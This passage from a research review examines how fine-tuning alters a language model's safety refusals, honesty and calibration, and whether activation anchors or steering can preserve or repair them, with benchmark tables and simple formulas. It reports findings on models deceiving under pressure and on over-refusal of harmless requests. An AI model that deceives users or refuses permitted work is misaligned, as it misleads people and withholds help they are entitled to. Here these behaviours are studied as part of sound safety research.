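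Preventive steering can also block learning. Grant and colleagues trained a model on malicious answers written in capital letters. Steering strongly enough to cut the model's malice score from 92 to 38 out of 100 also halved its use of capitals. Kaczér and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, steering with an "evil" vector could stop a model from learning its task at all.

### Deception and calibration

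To measure deception, researchers need to know what the model would say without an incentive to lie. The MASK benchmark asks a question plainly, then asks it again under pressure, and checks whether the answers conflict. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used MASK on versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On one part of the test, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong math and 56.9 after training on correct math.

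Fine-tuning on harmless data did not increase deception. On a second benchmark, the original model deceived in 26.9% of cases, and versions trained on correct code, math and medical answers did so in 22 to 25%. Benign fine-tuning often weakens refusals, though, so a model that refuses less has not necessarily become more deceptive.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, come closest to repairing deception with the original model's states. They took an honesty direction $\hat{v}$ from the original Llama 3.3 70B by comparing truthful and evasive replies. One of their methods changes a token's state only if its component along $\hat{v}$ falls below a threshold $m$:

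$$h' = h + (s - \hat{v}^{\top}h)\,\hat{v} \quad \text{if } \hat{v}^{\top}h < m$$

The target $s$ comes from the typical value in truthful replies. A projection anchor would use the original model's value for the same text.

Training on risky financial advice, a known cause of emergent misalignment, lowered the model's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4%, well above the original score, so the method did more than restore the model's original honesty. In a separate test, steering had a similar effect on the original model, raising its score from 53.6% to 81.2%. As Herbster and colleagues argue, the steering direction still works after fine-tuning, but these results don't show that drift along it caused the drop in honesty.

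Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, changes less predictably. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that fine-tuning worsened it in 112 of 216 configurations and improved it in 104. The confidence scores came from token probabilities and from agreement between repeated answers. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that fine-tuning generally worsened calibration when models were asked to state their confidence. In one setting, the average squared error of the stated confidence rose by 14.7 points, or by 9.1 with a training method designed to limit forgetting. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a model to agree with wrong answers raised calibration error by 0.006, which was not statistically significant.

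None of these studies tries to preserve honesty by penalizing changes in hidden states during training, and no other published study appears to do so. HCNR matches activations only after training, Kaplan and colleagues' penalty applies to outputs, and preventive steering does not use the original states as a reference.

### Could a refusal anchor bring back "I don't know"?

An anchor built for harmful requests might also protect admissions of ignorance. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contains a question about something fictional or unknowable, an unsafe request, and an answerable counterpart to each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A classifier trained on safety refusals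 classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals was correct on only 58 to 63% of the safety cases.

A safety direction with a cosine of 0.75 to the knowledge direction accounts for about 56% of that direction's squared length, so anchoring the safety direction would also hold part of the knowledge direction. But Joad and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for requests that lack information or exceed the model's abilities, so the anchor might protect some admissions less than others.

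More refusals of this kind wouldn't necessarily make a model more honest. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found a direction shared by three kinds of unanswerable question. Adding it made three models abstain on 88 to 93% of ordinary trivia questions that they had been willing to answer. With the direction added, Llama 3.1 falsely claimed there was no record of anyone who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, though Cleopatra did. Subtracting the same direction made the models answer 72 to 100% of harmful requests, so making a model less ready to abstain can also weaken its safety refusals.

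An anchor is less likely than steering to make a model decline answerable questions, because the anchor's target varies with the question. Suppose a model declines whenever its refusal coordinate exceeds 3, and the original model's coordinate is 4 on an unanswerable question and 1 on an answerable one. Fine-tuning lowers these values by 2, to 2 and −1, so the model answers both questions. A perfect anchor restores 4 and 1, so the model again declines only the unanswerable question. Steering that adds 5 to the fine-tuned values gives 7 and 4, so the model declines both questions.

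In practice, anchors hold these values only approximately, and only on chosen inputs. An anchor on harmful prompts could raise the coordinate on every question, so the model would say "I don't know" more often without getting better at recognizing when it doesn't know. Counting those answers would make this look like an improvement. Measuring the refusal gap between questions the particular model knows the answer to and those it doesn't would reveal the problem, but nobody seems to have done this under a refusal anchor.

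## When an anchor removes changes the developer wanted

Developers fine-tune a model to change it, and an anchor limits change. The two conflict only when the wanted change has a component in whatever the anchor protects and occurs on inputs the anchor affects. An anchor on the refusal direction doesn't interfere with a math task that leaves that direction alone, nor does an anchor on harmful prompts if its effect stays on those prompts. Kaczér and colleagues' redefined operators met both conditions, because the KL penalty kept the model close to its original answers on the problems it was supposed to relearn.

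### How much of a change survives

The simplest case has a single coordinate $z$ of the hidden state. Let $z_0$ be its value in the original model and $z^*$ the value that suits the training data best. Suppose the task loss grows with the squared distance from $z^*$, and the penalty with the squared distance from $z_0$:

$$L(z) = \frac{k}{2}(z - z^*)^2 + \lambda (z - z_0)^2$$

The minimum is at $z = (kz^* + 2\lambda z_0)/(k + 2\lambda)$, so training keeps this share of the wanted change:

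$$\frac{z - z_0}{z^* - z_0} = \frac{k}{k + 2\lambda}$$

The number $k$ measures how strongly the data pull on the coordinate. For $k = 1$, training keeps 83% of the change at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 20% at $\lambda = 2$. These figures are only illustrative, because a real model has many coordinates with different values of $k$, and published anchor strengths multiply different quantities.

Still, the formula may explain why an anchor can help. If harmless data pull weakly on refusal ($k = 0.1$) but strongly on the skill the developer wants ($k = 1$), an anchor of strength 0.1 on both coordinates keeps 83% of the new skill but only 33% of the drift in refusal. That advantage disappears when the data pull just as hard on refusal, either because a customer has included harmful examples or because the developer wants the model to refuse less.

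For a projection anchor with a squared penalty, the loss also depends on direction. If the wanted change has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the protected direction, and the data pull equally in all directions, the share kept along the wanted direction is

$$1 - c^2\,\frac{2\lambda}{k + 2\lambda}$$

At $k = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, training with a projection anchor keeps all of a change perpendicular to the protected direction, 80% of one with a cosine of 0.5 to it, and 20% of one that lies entirely along it. A whole-state anchor of the same strength keeps 20% in every case. How much of a wanted change a projection anchor removes therefore depends on how far refusal overlaps with what other tasks need, and researchers disagree about the extent of that overlap.

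### Is safety separate from other abilities?

Several studies assume that safety occupies a small subspace of its own. *LoX* (2025) defines the safety subspace as the space spanned by the largest directions of the weight change from safety training. It hypothesizes that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting those directions.

Measurements in *Safety at One Shot* fit this picture. For training on a refusal, the top 20 directions accounted for 86 to 95% of the gradient's squared length, depending on the model. Moving a damaged model's weights along 20 such directions was enough to restore its safety. Some of this concentration is automatic, because each token in an example adds at most one direction to a weight matrix's gradient, and the example contains only a few short sentences. Even though the subspace is small, other tasks might depend on the same 20 directions.

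*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) gives better evidence that harmful changes can be separated from the ones the developer wanted. Its method, GuardSpace, uses a projector to stop weight updates from shifting the model's activations on harmful prompts. Removing the projector raised the harmful score from 3.6% to 52.0%, while task accuracy rose only from 28.0% to 28.6%. In this experiment, the model could learn almost all of the task without the updates that made it harmful.

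Seth and colleagues call the low-dimensional account contested and cite Ponkshe and colleagues for the opposing view. The main evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues is that keeping only the part of a later update along the main directions of safety training preserved more of the update's effect than keeping only the part along random directions. This was true both for updates trained on 20,000 math problems and for those trained on 4,000 harmful examples.

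The table shows the share of each effect that remained with a quarter of the directions. The shares come from GSM8K accuracy and from AdvBench harmfulness scores on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Model | Math gain, main directions | Math gain, random directions | Harmful increase, main directions | Harmful increase, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
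| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |

The main directions preserved more of the harmful effect than random ones in all five models, and more of the math gain in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training, good or bad, has a large effect in these directions. But in Llama-2 7B and the two larger Qwen models, the main directions' advantage over random ones was larger for harmful training than for math, so the two effects may be partly separable. The shares of the math gain preserved are rough, because the paper rounds accuracy to whole percentage points and Qwen2.5 7B gained only seven points.

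The printed scores for the update trained on mixed data, 20% of it harmful, are hard to interpret. Ponkshe and colleagues describe removing directions, but the scores approach those of the full update as the share of directions grows, as one would expect if the directions were kept. Either way, the main directions were no better than random ones at separating the two effects. At half of the directions, Llama-2 7B had 25% accuracy and a harmful score of 2.15 with the main directions, and 26% and 2.09 with random ones.

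They also compared the weight updates from safety, harmful and math training in pairs. The safety and harmful updates were never the pair with the most overlap, in any layer of any model. If safety had its own subspace, those two should overlap the most, because safety training and harmful training should mostly change the same directions, in opposite ways.

A related problem is that methods for finding safety-critical weights can select different weights when the harmful prompts change. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran existing methods on ten sets of harmful prompts. For methods that select single weights or neurons, between 28% and 72% of those selected at least once were selected every time. For a method that selects LoRA weights, the share was as low as 1%.

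Ten selections can have most of their members in common and still score only about 0.5. If they shared 90% of their members and the remaining 10% were unique to each, the ratio would be $0.9/1.9 \approx 0.47$. When Li and colleagues removed everything that also mattered for ordinary instructions, the ratios for single weights and neurons fell to between 0.14 and 0.37. Much of what the ten selections shared was evidently not specific to safety.

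Most of this evidence concerns weights, whereas activation anchors keep hidden states close to their original values. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a direction can control refusal in a given model, but doubt that such directions carry only safety and remain stable through fine-tuning. An anchor can work without a purely safety-related direction, as long as anchoring the direction preserves refusals and the model can learn the task without changing it.

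Whether that second requirement is met depends on the task. Llama-2 kept its entire 24-point gain in reasoning under ProCon, but Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard scored 9 to 10 points below LoRA on math. Measuring separability for each model and task may be more useful than looking for one answer for all language models.

### Refusals that the developer wants to change

Separating refusal from other abilities does not help when the developer wants to change refusal itself. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less often when security professionals ask for legitimate help. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), the model can analyze compiled software for malware and weaknesses, and OpenAI was expanding its access program to thousands of verified professionals. Anthropic's *Claude Gov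 models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that refuse less when working with classified information. A hospital might similarly want a model to discuss lethal drug doses with its pharmacists.

An anchor penalizes changes the developer wanted exactly as it penalizes accidental ones. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal coordinate is above 3, and the coordinate is 4 when a user asks how a piece of malware works. A security company trains the model on approved answers that pull the coordinate toward 1. In the one-coordinate formula with $k = 1$, an anchor of strength 0.1 lets the coordinate fall to 1.5, and the model answers. An anchor of strength 2 stops it at 3.4, and the model still refuses. The anchor would have the same effect if careless training on unrelated data pulled just as hard toward 1, but in that case the developer would want it.

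Anchoring may restore refusals of approved questions even if the developer leaves those questions out of the anchor inputs. Lu and colleagues found that anchoring on a single harmful prompt preserved refusals of many others. This effect is useful when the developer wants to keep all refusals, but it could extend to questions the developer has just approved.

The developer could also change the reference model. They could first train the model on the approved answers without an anchor, check the result, and use it as the reference in later fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues did something similar when they penalized divergence from a copy that had already learned the answer format. The initial training would have no protection, so the developer would need to test whether the model had also begun to answer questions that nobody approved.

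### Training against over-refusal

Developers also fine-tune models to stop refusing harmless requests, a change that overlaps only partly with the refusal direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* studied Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as translating a sentence about a dangerous chemical or judging the sentiment of a violent one. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. By the formula above, a projection anchor on the harmful-refusal direction with $k = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$ would keep 87% of a change along the over-refusal direction.

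The shared component still has a large effect on behavior. Removing the harmful-refusal direction cut mistaken refusals from 55% to 25% and correct refusals from 65% to 20%. More than half of the mistaken refusals therefore depended on the component that such an anchor would preserve. If training against over-refusal works partly by reducing this component, an anchor could bring many of those refusals back.

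A method that steers each task separately did better. It eliminated the mistaken refusals, but correct refusals still fell to 30%. Even a targeted correction therefore made this model much less safe, so a developer who trains against over-refusal may need an anchor to preserve correct refusals, even though it could also restore mistaken ones. The samples were small, with 48 over-refusals and 75 refusals of harmful requests in the main dataset, and the study tested steering, not an anchor.

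Ordinary measurements of false refusals don't show whether an anchor removes changes the developer wanted, either. SPECTRA's low figures, for example, come from everyday instructions that models seldom refuse, so they don't show whether its repair would undo training against over-refusal. A direct test would be to train a model, with and without an anchor, to answer a set of questions it used to refuse, and then measure how often it refuses those questions, similar questions it should still refuse, and unrelated harmful requests.

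### Comparisons under shared conditions

Studies of anchors usually differ in their models, data and judges, which makes the anchors' side effects hard to compare. Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library, to run the same tests on different safety methods. It covers methods that edit the weights after fine-tuning, change the fine-tuning itself, train a finished model against harmful answers, or steer hidden states during use. They include Vaccine, Booster, Lisa, AsFT, the first-token constraint, AlphaSteer and CAST. Seth and colleagues don't describe any of these methods as penalizing the distance between the fine-tuned and original models' hidden states, so SafeTune's results are only indirect evidence about activation anchors.

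The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, averaged over seven benchmarks, in the four settings used to compare different kinds of method. Task Arithmetic edits the weights after fine-tuning, SafeGrad changes the gradients during fine-tuning, and NPO trains the fine-tuned model against harmful answers.

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task Arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
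|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

In nine of the 12 cases, the protected or repaired model refused more than the original. A perfect anchor would have matched the original's rate. Task Arithmetic can exceed it because it adds the weight difference between the original and a version with extra preference training. Refusing more harmful requests may be welcome, but a model that refuses nearly everything could also reach a rate of 99.1%. SafeTune includes 1,320 harmless prompts that sound dangerous to test for this, but Seth and colleagues report no scores on them.

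Complete measurements of capability are available only for the math and legal versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A method labeled "SafeGrad/Vaccine" in the paper's text, although these are two different methods, scored 8.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K and 10.1 points higher on a test of professional law. The model may have learned more under protection, or ordinary fine-tuning may have damaged abilities the original model already had, and the method limited the damage by letting the model change less. The original model's scores would help distinguish these explanations. SCRUB, a weight repair with no term to protect capability, reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero.

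Seven other training methods, including Lisa and AsFT, hardly improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not transfer across model families. Their refusal rates were at most 22%. AsFT is the most similar of these to an anchor, though it constrains weights rather than activations. All the comparisons used single runs and one training recipe, so they are more reliable for detecting large failures than for ranking the leading methods.

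### A loan model and a clinical model

The loan-decision model is a case where the original model's behavior is itself a poor target. Seth and colleagues first repaired the loan-decision model's weights and then added mild steering in the early layers. The table gives the refusal rates for general harmful requests and for adversarial prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that cite protected attributes, and a score for the quality of loan decisions.

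| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Fair-lending prompts refused | Protected attributes cited | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Repaired weights | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Repaired weights and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

All the fair-lending figures are multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test of only 24 prompts. The final model would then have refused two of them, the same number as the original. A perfect anchor could not have done better, and the anchored model would still have cited protected attributes in two thirds of its answers. If the anchor had held the whole state on loan applications, it could also have removed the improvement in decision quality. To fix the discrimination, the developer would have to train the model to refuse prompts that the original answered,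 and an anchor on those prompts would resist that change.

Seth and colleagues traced most of the problem to the late layers, but steering those layers aggressively made the model much worse at its task. They also filtered the final system's outputs but did not measure the filter's contribution separately.

Three weight repairs were compared on the clinical model, which was trained on patient–doctor consultations. RESTA and Task Arithmetic both add a safety vector to the weights, while SafeMerge blends selected layers with those of a safer model.

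| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task Arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge took 4.3 seconds and recovered about half of the refusals lost on HarmBench and about 70% of those lost on AdvBench. The results of a repair depend heavily on its strength. Task Arithmetic at full strength, five times the setting in the table, left the model with a refusal rate of 13.5% and an exam accuracy of 20.7%.

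The exam scores can't show whether these repairs preserved what the developer wanted. Fine-tuning made the model sound more like a helpful clinician but slightly lowered its exam accuracy. A repair that completely undid the fine-tuning would score 52.5%, so SafeMerge's 53.1% could come from a model that kept its new manner or one that lost it. A better test would be to have clinicians compare the model's replies to patients before and after the repair.
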